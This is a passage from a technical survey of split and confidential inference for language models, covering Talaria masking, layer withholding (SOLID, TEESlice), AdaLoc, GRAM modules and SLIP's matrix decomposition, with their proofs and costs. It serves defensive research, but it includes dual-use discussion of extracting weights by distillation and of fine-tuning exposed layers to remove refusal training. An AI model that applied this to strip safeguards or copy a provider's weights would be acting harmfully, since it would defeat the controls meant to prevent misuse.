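It is also easy to mistake a failed measurement for a successful defence, or the reverse. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, went back over privacy claims from their own research on split training and sorted them into five groups:

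- **Breach:** an attack that had passed its checks recovered more than the agreed limit.
- **Non-detection:** an attack that had passed its checks stayed within the limit, which doesn't rule out a better attack.
- **Undetermined:** the necessary tests were missing or had failed their own checks.
- **Invalid:** an error meant that the test measured something else.
- **Out of scope:** the claim went beyond the attacker or system that the experiment covered.

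In one set of 19 configurations, only 4 of the 24 required tests passed their checks, but those four were enough to establish breaches in 13 configurations. The other six configurations failed because the model became too inaccurate or gained too little from the server's layers. In another experiment, a coding error paired each activation with the next token instead of the current one, so the scores did not measure whether the attacker could recover the input.

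A privacy test can also work correctly but miss a leak in data it doesn't cover. In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026), the same two researchers examined a system that hid 32 real activations among 48 decoys. The system passed a privacy check on the activations, but nobody had checked the gradients that the client sent to the server during training. The decoys' gradients were exactly zero, which identified the real activations in every message examined. Split inference sends no gradients, so it doesn't have this leak.

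If a content filter at a split flags nothing, the traffic may be harmless, or the filter may not work on the activations it receives. To find out which, the provider would have to send known harmful prompts through the same client layers, with and without the defences that users might install.

### Keeping the text from the provider altogether

Talaria, a system by Huang and colleagues, hides both the prompt and the answer without changing the model's output. It runs entirely in the provider's data centre and splits each layer by type of operation. An ordinary GPU does the multiplications involving the model's weights. A confidential virtual machine (a virtual machine inside a TEE) does everything else, including computing attention scores and choosing each token. The client uses remote attestation to check the virtual machine's software before sending it a prompt.

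The virtual machine disguises its activations before the GPU multiplies them. Let E be the activations, W a table of weights and M a random mask. The virtual machine sends E + M, and the GPU returns

(E + M)W = EW + MW.

The virtual machine then subtracts MW to get the true result, EW. It has to compute MW without having W, so at setup it sends the GPU a fixed table P and stores the product PW. For each new token, it draws a secret table S and uses the mask M = SP. It can then calculate MW by itself as S(PW). P has fewer rows than W, so PW alone doesn't determine W.

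With Talaria, token recovery fell from about 97.5% to 1.34% for prompts and 1.25% for answers. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for masks that vary in every direction, but the masks they use don't, because P has fewer rows than W. The evidence for those masks is therefore only experimental. Having fewer rows protects the provider's weights but somewhat reduces the user's privacy. Huang and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol, and they leave out physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware.

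The provider's GPU handles only masked numbers and details such as the length of the prompt and the answer. These details are enough for rate limits, billing and account closure, but content logs, text filters and probes on the GPU would not work on masked data. The provider also chooses the software that runs in the virtual machine, and Huang and colleagues rely on this control to stop clients from using the machine to extract the weights. Although they do not describe a content filter, the provider could put one there, where the text is readable, and let out only the verdict, with remote attestation to confirm that the filter ran. This would ease the conflict between privacy and screening, because no person at the provider would need to read the text, but users would have to accept software that checks their requests and may report them.

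*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps a client's queries private without secure hardware. It divides the work between two servers, and neither can extract any information about the queries, even if it breaks the protocol's rules, provided the two don't collude. The client can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. A client needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2 70B, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference, and adds no work for the servers beyond running the model.

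The two operators could still limit each customer's usage or close an account. They couldn't filter prompts by content unless they pooled their information, which would break the assumption that protects the user. They also couldn't quietly replace a harmful answer with a safer one, because the client's check is meant to catch altered results. The protocol is for open-weight models, so a customer whom both operators turn away can run the same model elsewhere.

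## Which layers to withhold

A split protects a safeguard only if the layers on the user's machine are of little use without the rest. Withholding nearly the whole model would ensure this, but the server would then have to do almost all the computation. Researchers have therefore looked for the smallest part of the model that can be withheld to make the rest unusable.

An attacker can replace the withheld layers with new ones trained to reproduce the full model's answers. The useful measure of protection is therefore how well the model works after this repair, rather than how badly it works with the layers missing.

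### Shielding the most sensitive layers

The early designs were for small models, mostly image classifiers, on phones and similar devices. The withheld part ran in a TEE on the same device. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) notes that a whole model can run about 50 times more slowly inside a TEE, so designers shielded only the part they thought most sensitive and ran the rest on the ordinary processor.

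DarkneTZ, which Mo and colleagues presented in 2020, put the last layers in the TEE, mainly to stop attackers from working out which examples the model was trained on. The choice was sensible for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that shielding the last 17% of the computation, on average, protected privacy as well as shielding all of it. However, they had to shield 82% to get as much protection against copying as full shielding gave.

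DarkneTZ is weak against copying partly because the user can see what enters and leaves the layers in the TEE. In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that all of this data passes through memory the attacker can read, which supplies examples of exactly what the missing layers do. Their design runs two versions of the network side by side and sends activations into the TEE but never back out. On a Raspberry Pi, it used up to 2.45 times less TEE memory than running the whole model inside the TEE, but was at most 1.22 times faster.

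### Five ways to divide an image classifier

Zhang and colleagues compared five published methods for choosing which part of a model to shield. Their attacker copied the exposed weights, filled in the missing weights from a public model of the same type, and trained this replica on the original's answers, using fewer than 1% as many examples as the original was trained on. The TEE returned only the predicted label. The table compares the replica's accuracy with the accuracy the attacker achieved when the TEE held the whole model, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

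| What the TEE held | Design | Replica's accuracy (everything shielded = 1) | Computation to shield for full protection against copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 4.28 | – |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 82% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03 | 95% |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 3.91 | 91% |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 3.76 | 95% |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 | – |
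| Small added modules | TEESlice | 1.23 | 5% |

All five existing designs did little better than no protection. For one classifier that sorts images into 100 categories, the replica was right 82% of the time with nothing shielded, 70% with DarkneTZ and 15% with everything shielded. Shielding more of the network helped, but the amount needed varied unpredictably. When the last layers of the same network were shielded, the amount needed was 39% of the computation on two datasets and 100% on the other two.

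Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training the model before dividing it. Training on the private data changed every weight, including the ones that designers later left exposed.

TEESlice divides the model before training. It starts from a public model and adds small modules, each about an eighteenth the size of the layer it accompanies. It trains only these modules on the private data, then removes the least important ones in rounds, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The TEE holds the remaining modules and the non-linear steps, while the GPU runs the public layers on masked activations, much as in Talaria. An attacker who copies everything outside the TEE gets only the public model.

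Accuracy fell by only 0.34% on average, excluding the smallest network. On a desktop computer, one classifier processed 47 to 65 images a second, compared with 8 inside the TEE and 289 with no protection.

A provider could build on an open-weight language model in the same way, but the modules would have to contain all of the provider's improvements over that model. A provider whose advantage comes from pretraining a better model from scratch has no public part to expose.

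### Withholding the first layers of a language model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extended the question to language models. They want banks, hospitals and government agencies to be able to run a closed model on their own premises and fine-tune it on private data, with a few layers locked in secure hardware. They call this arrangement semi-open and their method for choosing which layers to lock SOLID.

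Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture of every layer and the weights of the exposed ones. The attacker can query the model and see the final answers and the vectors that leave the withheld layers, but has to train replacements for those layers from random weights. Half of the 51,000 training examples come from exam-style questions and half from general instructions. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack: retraining the whole model on the answers, retraining only the replacement layers on the answers, and training the replacement layers on the withheld layers' outputs.

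They measure success by the distillation ratio. If I is the set of withheld layers,

R(I) = (replica's expected score) / (original's expected score).

A ratio of 1 means the replica does as well as the original. R([L]) is the ratio when the provider withholds all L layers. SOLID looks for the smallest group of layers, starting from the input, that gives a ratio at most 5% above R([L]) when withheld.

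The experiments covered Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). For the largest, Huang and colleagues compared withholding the first two of its 80 layers with withholding the last two. These are some of the scores after the attacker retrained the whole model:

| Test | Original | Replica, all layers withheld | Replica, first two withheld | Replica, last two withheld |
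| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday physics, two options (PIQA) | 80.7 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 79.1 |
| Academic subjects, four options (MMLU) | 63.1 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 63.6 |
| Trivia, open answers (TriviaQA) | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Average ratio over 17 scores | 100% | 22.6% | 21.7% | 74.9% |

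The attacker recovered essentially none of the model's ability, despite the ratio of 22%. On multiple-choice questions, the replica did no better than guessing, which gets half of the two-option questions and a quarter of the four-option ones right. On tests that required it to write an answer, it scored zero or close to it. When the last two layers were withheld instead, the replica matched the original on academic questions and scored about half as high in mathematics and programming.

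The other two attacks did no better when the first two layers were withheld, with ratios of 22.6% and 22.4%. With one layer of Llama2-7B withheld, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio only from 25.1% to 25.5%. Withholding only the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, gave ratios of 74% to 89% across four of the models.

Two layers out of 80 make up 2.5% of the model. The paper's text gives 1.25%, which is the share for one layer. Withholding less than a full layer was not enough. In Llama2-7B, when only the first layer's attention weights were withheld (about 1% of the model), the replica still reached 56% of the original's average score. Withholding the whole layer (about 3%) cut this to 29%, which is chance level with this averaging method.

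Testing every possible choice of withheld layers by attacking it would be slow, so SOLID instead puts random weights in those layers and measures the model's error before any retraining. This assumes that retraining changes a large model's weights only slightly. The error predicted the attack results well for four models (correlations between −0.92 and −0.98) but poorly for OPT-350M, a much smaller model (about −0.33).

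These results have a weak baseline. In the baseline, every layer is withheld and the attacker trains a 70-billion-weight network from random weights on 51,000 examples, which was unlikely to work. "As secure as withholding everything" therefore means secure against an attacker who starts from random weights. An attacker who has only a model's answers can instead start from an existing open-weight model, so black-box extraction is a more serious threat than this baseline suggests.

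### Why early layers are harder to replace

Protection fades at different depths in different models. In Llama2-7B, withholding any one of the layers tested up to about the 14th of 32 kept the replica near chance. Withholding layer 20 let the replica recover 51% of the original's average score, and withholding layer 30 let it recover 86%. With Mistral-7B, the replica stayed close to chance until the withheld layer was about layer 22. In both Phi models, withholding the first pair of layers worked, but withholding the next pair let the replica recover 56%. OPT-350M was an exception, because withholding its middle layers protected it best.

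Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the transition. It describes a simplified transformer with no feed-forward steps, in which each layer computes

φ(X) = X + SX,

where X holds one vector per token and S holds the attention weights. Attention averages vectors across tokens. In this model, whatever the vectors have in common doubles at every layer, while the differences between them grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. After enough layers the common part swamps the differences. Every token then has the same vector, and the model can no longer tell them apart.

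Suppose the attacker replaces a single layer at a fraction α of the way through the model. The replacement introduces a random common part, which the remaining layers keep doubling. As the number of layers approaches infinity, the common part wins if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, so the transition comes at

α* = 1 − log₂(1 + β).

If β were 0.5, α* would be about 0.42, so replacing a layer in the first 42% of the model would almost certainly make the output collapse. Beyond that point, the theorem guarantees only that there is some model and some input for which the output does not collapse.

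Besides infinite depth and attention-only layers, the theorem assumes that the attacker has all the other layers exactly right. A more basic problem is that the growth rates in the proof also apply to the original model, so its output would collapse too for any input whose token vectors don't sum to exactly zero. The theorem therefore can't explain why a replica does worse than the original, and the case for withholding early layers rests on the experiments.

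A simpler explanation for those experiments is that the later layers learned to work with activations in the form that the original first layers produce. Until replacement first layers produce very similar activations, the knowledge in the exposed layers is unusable, and every later layer can make the error worse. Replacing the last layer is much easier, because the activations that reach it already contain most of the answer.

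This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no advantage in shielding early layers. Their attacker replaced the shielded layers with those of a public model, whose first layers already produced activations in roughly the right form, whereas SOLID's attacker started from random weights. Early layers may therefore be hard to replace only when no closely related model is public. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who starts from a related model, although providers often publish smaller or older models from the same family.

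### Fine-tuning the exposed layers

All these experiments measure how much general ability an attacker recovers. They don't test whether a safeguard still works, and a user can defeat some safeguards without building a replica.

With SOLID, the user has 78 of Llama2-70B's 80 layers and can fine-tune them while the withheld layers keep working normally. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage. After fine-tuning for mathematics, the model scored 62.4 with the first two layers withheld, 64.1 with none withheld and 53.2 with all withheld. For programming, the scores were 44.0, 44.6 and 24.9. Preference training, which developers use to shape how a chat model behaves, worked as well with two layers withheld as with none.

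Refusal training shapes behaviour in the same way, and fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is enough to undo it in an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning the exposed layers would remove refusals, but a user who can teach the model mathematics can probably also teach it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A provider that adopted SOLID should assume that it can no longer enforce refusal training.

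Withholding the first layers works better for filters, because it reverses the usual split. In ordinary split inference, the client runs those layers and sends activations to the server. Here, the withheld layers receive the tokens themselves, including each answer token when it is fed back for the next pass. A filter attached to these layers could read the whole conversation as text and refuse to process the next token. If the layers ran in a TEE on the customer's premises, the text wouldn't have to leave the building. However, the client would still see each token before the filter did, and nobody seems to have tested such a filter.

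The distillation ratio also sets the wrong threshold for this purpose. An attacker has no use for a replica that is worse than the best open-weight model, even if it recovers 75% of the original's score, but one that recovers 95% might be better than any model available for download. The provider needs to know whether a replica is better than the best open-weight model, particularly at the dangerous abilities it wants to restrict, and general benchmarks can't show this.

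The tested models are also old. SOLID's main tests used models from 2023, the largest with 70 billion weights. *SecureInfer* (2025), a later design that keeps selected parts of a language model in a TEE, still evaluated its defence on Llama 2. It is unknown whether withholding two layers would be enough for a leading model of 2026.

### Locking a model with scattered weights

One alternative to withholding a layer is to split every weight matrix by its singular values, and another is to remove individual weights from all over the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) takes the second approach with a system called AdaLoc. It selects a small set of especially influential weights, records their positions and values as a key, and sets those weights to zero in the distributed copy. Writing the values back restores the model.

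AdaLoc also restricts later updates to the weights that serve as the key. The owner can therefore adapt the model to a new task by sending authorised users a new key instead of a new model, and the distributed copy stays locked. With earlier locks, updating the model could make it usable without the key.

On a test with 100 image categories, the locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing, but this was measured before any attempt to repair the model. Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker only needs weights that work, not the original ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Magnitude design, which withholds the largest 1% of weights, the repaired replica was almost as good as one built with nothing withheld. AdaLoc selects weights differently, so that result may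 not carry over. AdaLoc's experiments covered image classifiers and small language models such as BERT, not models that generate long answers.

The key must also be delivered safely, because a user whose machine holds both the key and the locked model has the full working model. Wang and colleagues leave key storage and release to TEEs and assume that attackers can't break them. AdaLoc therefore protects a leaked copy of the locked model but doesn't by itself control what an authorised user does.

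### Withholding a single capability

Withholding layers makes the whole model useless to anyone who disconnects from the server. A provider worried about misuse may only need to withhold the model's dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM, a pretraining method meant to gather each restricted capability into a separate module that the provider can remove later.

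Each feed-forward step gets several small extra modules, one for each restricted subject. If h is the step's input, E₁ the main part and E₂ to E_N the modules, the output is

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. Most virology knowledge should therefore end up in the module. On ordinary text, the training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without one.

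Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared it with data filtering, which trains separate models without the restricted texts. They measured performance by the compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to do equally well on the same subject. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, but it needed one training run instead of five.

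The method did better than filtering when half the training texts had no subject labels. Its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which left the unlabelled texts in the main model's training data. The ratio doesn't fall to zero because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

This test is more relevant than a general distillation ratio because it measures the particular ability the provider wants to restrict. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed abilities by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training. Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort would partly restore the abilities even in filtered models.

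The evidence comes from models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size, which is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out harmful tasks. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Some restricted abilities may overlap too much with harmless ones to be separated.

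GRAM lets a provider give vetted users an ability that it withholds from everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. But running the main part of the model on a client and the modules on a server would be slow, because the modules sit in every layer. A 40-layer model would need 40 exchanges per token, which would take 0.8 seconds at 20 ms per round trip, not counting computation. It would be more practical to publish the model without its restricted modules and host the complete version for vetted users, who would then have to send their prompts to the provider.

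## Withholding the most important part of each weight matrix

Designs like SOLID withhold a few layers and give the client complete copies of the others. SLIP, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, instead splits individual matrices (tables of weights). A trusted machine keeps a small but important part of each split matrix, and the client gets the remainder. The client does nearly all the multiplying, and the trusted machine corrects the results so that the answer is the same as the original model's. The trusted machine can be the provider's server or a TEE beside the client's own processor.

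*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) restates the design with new definitions and proofs. It includes no experiments of its own and relies on those from 2024.

In theory, a provider could do without a trusted machine by using cryptographic obfuscation, which turns a program into a form that anyone can run but that reveals nothing except its inputs and outputs. In practice, obfuscation takes far too much time and storage to use on a language model, which does billions of multiplications for every token. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a much simpler program, the AND function on 32 bits. Obfuscating it takes 23.5 minutes, and the result fills 11.6 GB and takes 77 seconds to run.

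### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of components of the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one and σ, the singular value, is a positive number. When a component multiplies an activation, it takes the activation's extent along v, scales it by σ and outputs the result in the direction u. The u vectors of different components are at right angles to each other, and so are the v vectors. A component with a large σ has a strong effect on the output.

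Take the matrix W with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Its singular values are 10 and 2, and with a semicolon between rows, its two components are

[6 4; 4 6] = [5 5; 5 5] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The first component's output depends on the sum of the two numbers in an activation, and the second's on their difference. For the activation a = (2, 1), the first gives (15, 15) and the second gives (1, −1). These outputs add up to (16, 14), which is Wa.

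SLIP keeps the k largest components on the trusted machine and gives the client the rest:

W_C = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ and W_D = W − W_C.

The letters stand for Charlie and David, the designers' names for the trusted machine and the client. If k is 1 in the example, the trusted machine keeps [5 5; 5 5] and the client gets [1 −1; −1 1]. A client that used only its own part would get (1, −1) instead of (16, 14).

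An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and SLIP reports that withholding about 50 components is enough. The trusted machine can store these as separate vectors, so it does about 410,000 multiplications per token, or 2.4% of the 16.8 million that the whole matrix needs. The client's matrix is as large as the original, so the client saves no work on it.

The scheme withholds the components with the largest singular values because these values fall off roughly exponentially in the important layers of several popular models. A few components therefore account for much of each matrix's effect.

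Withholding only one component isn't safe. Because the components are at right angles to each other, the exposed ones determine the direction of the missing one, and a few queries to the model reveal its strength. SLIP therefore withholds at least two. It argues that the same algebra can't recover two or more missing components, but it doesn't prove that any particular number is enough.

### The masked exchange

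The simplest way to use the two parts together would leak the model. The trusted machine would send the client the activation a, the client would return W_D a, and the trusted machine would add W_C a and apply the layer's non-linear step. The output would be correct, but the client would see the true activations before and after the matrix. Every token would give the client more equations in the unknown weights, and eventually it could solve for the weights.

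SLIP masks the activation with random noise, much as Talaria does. The trusted machine draws a random vector r, calculates c = W_D r in advance and sends a + r. The client returns

W_D(a + r) = W_D a + c.

The trusted machine subtracts c and adds W_C a, which gives Wa.

For the noise to hide the activation completely, every masked value must be equally likely. This is impossible with ordinary numbers, which have no upper limit, so SLIP keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 101, for example, 102 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 100. Here is the exchange for the matrix above, with a = (2, 1) and r = (100, 40):

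| Step | Machine | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare the correction | Trusted | W_D r = (60, −60) | (60, 41) |
| Mask the activation | Trusted | a + r = (102, 41) | (1, 41) |
| Multiply | Client | W_D(1, 41) = (−40, 40) | (61, 40) |
| Remove the noise | Trusted | (61, 40) − (60, 41) | (1, −1) |
| Add the withheld part | Trusted | (1, −1) + (15, 15) | (16, 14) |

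The answer is exactly Wa. The client saw only (1, 41), and for any activation, exactly one noise vector would have produced this message. All noise vectors are equally likely, so the message contains no information about the activation. Cryptographers call noise used this way a one-time pad.

Weights and activations are fractions, so an implementation has to scale them, round them to whole numbers, and choose a prime large enough for every result to fit. The output then exactly matches the rounded model's output.

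### What the theorem proves and assumes

SLIP's security depends on how the designers divide the weights (the decomposition) and what the machines send each other (the protocol). In the definitions below, Θ is the full model, Θ_D the client's part, x the input and Π(x) the output of the protocol.

| Property | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Useful decomposition | The withheld part carries most of the model's value, so the exposed part performs badly alone |
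| Parameter-dense decomposition | The withheld part is small, so the client can do most of the computing |
| Safe decomposition | Having Θ_D gives an attacker no real advantage over querying the model |
| Correct protocol | If both machines follow the protocol, Π(x) = Θ(x) |
| Efficient protocol | The trusted machine does at most a small fraction, such as a tenth, of the work of running the whole model |
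| Secure protocol | The messages teach the client nothing beyond x, Θ(x) and Θ_D |

The first two properties come from the 2024 version. Jain and colleagues give a formal definition only of safety, using a model's risk, which is its average error on a task. One model is an ε-approximation of another if

risk(copy) ≤ (1 + ε) × risk(original).

A decomposition is safe if, for every efficient attacker who builds an ε₁-approximation from Θ_D and queries to the full model, another efficient attacker can build an ε₂-approximation from queries alone, with ε₂ close to ε₁.

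A protocol is defined as secure if there is a simulator, a program that receives only x, Θ(x) and Θ_D and produces messages that the client can't tell from the real ones. With such a program, the client could have produced everything it saw by itself, so it learned nothing new from the exchange. SLIP's simulator only has to draw random numbers, because the masked activations are indistinguishable from them.

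The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest-but-curious client learns nothing further from the exchange, however much computing power it has. In practice, the noise would come from a pseudorandom generator, so the guarantee would also depend on nobody being able to predict the generator's output. Jain and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, weak randomness and network weaknesses, and they recommend using SLIP alongside confidential hardware.

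The theorem doesn't show that the decomposition is safe. If an attacker can repair W_D with some fine-tuning, the provider loses the model even though the protocol is formally secure. An earlier design, which withheld the last layer, gives reason for caution. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* reports that querying such a model was enough to build a functionally equivalent replica.

Safety is also defined only relative to what an attacker can achieve through queries, so if a model is easy to copy from its answers, a decomposition can meet the definition without preventing the copy. The word "efficient" is a problem too, because in cryptography it usually means that running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, which does little to distinguish an attack that costs a thousand dollars from one that costs a billion. Jain and colleagues suggest that, for extraction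 attacks, it could instead mean using far less computing than retraining the model from scratch.

The proof also covers a narrower system than the one in the 2024 experiments. It applies to a plain network in which each layer is a matrix followed by a non-linear step, and every matrix is split. Jain and colleagues say the protocol works for any layer of this form. But a transformer's attention step also multiplies activations by one another, which the proof doesn't cover. SLIP uses a separate two-step exchange for attention.

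The 2024 design splits only the matrices judged critical and leaves the other layers entirely to the client. When an unsplit layer follows a split one, the trusted machine has to send the client the true activation. The client therefore sees unmasked activations before and after each run of split layers. The newer proof doesn't cover this lower-overhead arrangement.

### Clients that deviate from the protocol

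Assuming an honest-but-curious client is optimistic when the user owns the machine. A dishonest client could return wrong results on purpose and study how the model's answers change. SLIP-SEC's main technical addition is a check that detects these wrong results, based on Freivalds's 1977 method for verifying matrix multiplication without repeating it.

The trusted machine draws a secret random vector z and calculates zW_D in advance. When the client receives a masked activation m and returns y, the trusted machine tests whether

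z · y = (zW_D) · m.

In the example, let z = (3, 5), so zW_D = (−2, 2). The client received (1, 41) and returned (61, 40). Both sides of the test equal 80 modulo 101, so the reply passes. If the client had returned (62, 40), the left side would have been 83, and the trusted machine would have stopped the exchange.

A wrong reply passes by luck with a probability of one in p, where p is the prime. Using several secret vectors makes this much less likely. With k of them (here k counts secret vectors, not withheld components) and L layers, the chance of accepting a wrong final answer is at most

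L / pᵏ.

For 224 layers and a prime near two billion, this probability is about one in ten million with one secret vector and less than one in 10¹⁶ with two. Each check takes only a few vector products.

This bound concerns whether the answer is correct. The claim that a cheating client learns nothing about the weights has weaker support, because Jain and colleagues argue for it informally and don't construct a simulator for that case. They reason that even a dishonest client receives only masked activations, which look random no matter what the client sends back. The check also stops most altered computations before they produce an answer for the client to study.

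### Tests of the exposed part

Jain and colleagues offer only their 2024 experiments as evidence for SLIP's choice of components. They measured the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

In each test, the researchers removed the largest components from one matrix in one layer. For at least a few types of matrix in each model, removing fewer than ten components raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. These figures are averages over all the layers in a model, so a few very sensitive layers may account for much of the increase.

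The researchers also skipped one, three, five or seven consecutive blocks. Skipping early blocks did the most damage and skipping the last ones did less, which fits SOLID's finding that early layers are harder to replace.

These tests show that the withheld components are useful, but they provide little evidence about safety because nobody had tried to repair the model. The repair test used only Phi-2. The researchers prepared five versions, each with a different number of components and blocks withheld, and a sixth with random weights for comparison. They then fine-tuned the exposed parts with ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

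All the decomposed versions performed at chance level before fine-tuning. Those that gave the client 92% to 97.5% of the computation were hard to repair by fine-tuning, but exposing more of the model made repair easier. The provider might therefore have to keep 2.5% to 8% of the computation, at least for a model like Phi-2.

The test was weaker than the definition of safety requires, because the definition lets the attacker query the full model and this attacker trained on public data instead. The researchers also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. SOLID's attacker had the full model's answers and could retrain every weight. Phi-2 is also very small by 2026 standards, so the result is encouraging but not much evidence that a provider could safely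 expose most of a leading model.

### The cost of exchanges and fresh noise

The SLIP paper estimates the system's speed with a simulation; the system itself was not built. The simulation treated Llama 2 7B as a plain network of 224 matrices, seven in each of 32 blocks, and split the 70 matrices in ten of the blocks. The client was a small NVIDIA Jetson Nano computer and the trusted machine was a cloud server with a V100 graphics card. For one pass over 32 tokens, the estimate was 150 ms of computing on the client, 71 ms of data transfer and 0.66 ms of computing in the cloud. The cloud did about 1.5% as many operations as running the full model would take.

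The transfer figure is far too low. Each split matrix needs one message in each direction, and each message holds 4,096 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, the messages for 32 tokens come to about 74 MB, which would take about three seconds at the simulation's 25 MB/s. The simulation's formula also counts the 35 ms network delay only once, even though the client can't start on most matrices until the previous exchange has finished.

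Generating one token at a time transfers much less data, about 2.3 MB, but requires just as many exchanges. If 35 ms is the full round trip, 70 exchanges take 2.45 seconds per token. Some matrices share an input, so an implementation could combine their messages and make four exchanges per block instead of seven. That would still take 1.4 seconds per token, compared with 35 ms for an ordinary split with one exchange per token.

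*SLIP* mentions the option of putting a TEE in the same machine as the client's processor, which would remove the network delay. But *SLIM* reports that existing schemes with security guarantees have substantial overhead because they exchange data with the TEE so often.

The simulation leaves out the computation needed to correct for the noise. SLIP needs a new noise vector for every token at every split matrix, because reusing one would let the client cancel it out. Each noise vector needs its own correction, c = W_D r, which takes as much multiplication to calculate as the client does on the same matrix. For the 70 split matrices, the corrections require about 75 billion operations per pass, or 31% of the work of running the whole model. Counting them raises the trusted side's share of the computation from 1.5% to roughly a third.

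In SLIP-SEC, which splits every layer, preparing the corrections takes about as much multiplication as running the model. The protocol can meet its own efficiency condition only if this preparation doesn't count. The provider can choose when to do this work, for instance when its servers are idle, but still has to do it.

The trusted machine also has to store the corrections. With 70 split matrices and four bytes per number, they take up 1.15 MB per token, or about 570 MB for a 500-token answer. The noise doesn't need to be stored because the machine can regenerate it from a short seed.

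Talaria's fixed table avoids most of this work, but its masks lack the proof that fully random noise allows.

### Using SLIP to enforce safeguards

SLIP's stated purpose is to prevent theft, and neither version includes a content check. The trusted machine would still be a good place for a provider to add one. Because that machine helps compute every token, rate limits and account closure would work as long as the exposed part of the model is useless on its own. The theorem does not prove this assumption.

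The protocol also gives both machines the input and the output, so a filter on the trusted machine could read the whole conversation as text, as could a filter attached to SOLID's first layers. SLIP's masks protect only the weights, and the paper leaves hiding prompts from the provider to future work.

The two versions would protect refusal training to very different degrees. In the 2024 simulation, the client runs 22 of the model's 32 blocks in full, and nothing checks whether it has changed their weights. A user could probably fine-tune those blocks to remove refusals, just as users of SOLID could fine-tune the exposed layers.

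If every layer were split and the newer check were used, a client that altered its weights would return results that don't match W_D, and the trusted machine would stop. Refusals would then be about as hard to remove as on a hosted model, where users can try persuasive wording but can't change the weights. The check would also block legitimate fine-tuning unless the provider prepared new corrections and check values for the customised model. No published experiment has tested either kind of SLIP with a safeguard attached.

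## Disguising weights that run on the user's own processor

A SLIP client holds part of each important matrix exactly as the provider trained it. Other designs give the client the whole model with its weights disguised. A small TEE on the user's machine stores the key, the user's GPU does the heavy multiplication with the disguised weights, and the TEE converts each result into the one the original weights would have given. The provider needs no server while the model runs, and the user's text stays on the machine, but the user has every weight if the disguise fails.

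By September 2026, researchers had broken most of the published disguises, usually by finding something in the weights that the disguise left unchanged.

### Computing with disguised weights

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe the whole family with one equation:

R(X·O(W)) = XW.

Here X holds the activations, W is a weight matrix, O is the disguise and R is the recovery step. The TEE applies O to W and sends the result to the GPU. The GPU multiplies X by O(W), and the TEE applies R to the product. The TEE also runs the light non-linear steps between matrix multiplications.

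The obvious disguise, adding a secret random number to every weight, doesn't save the TEE any work. If X is the activations, W the weights and M the table of random numbers, the GPU returns XW + XM, and the TEE has to subtract XM. M is as large as W, so calculating XM takes as many multiplications as calculating XW. SLIP can prepare its corrections in advance because they depend only on the noise and the weights, but the TEE can't calculate XM until the user enters a prompt, because XM depends on the activations.

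Designers therefore use disguises with enough structure to be cheap to undo. Zhou and colleagues identify four building blocks in the published schemes:

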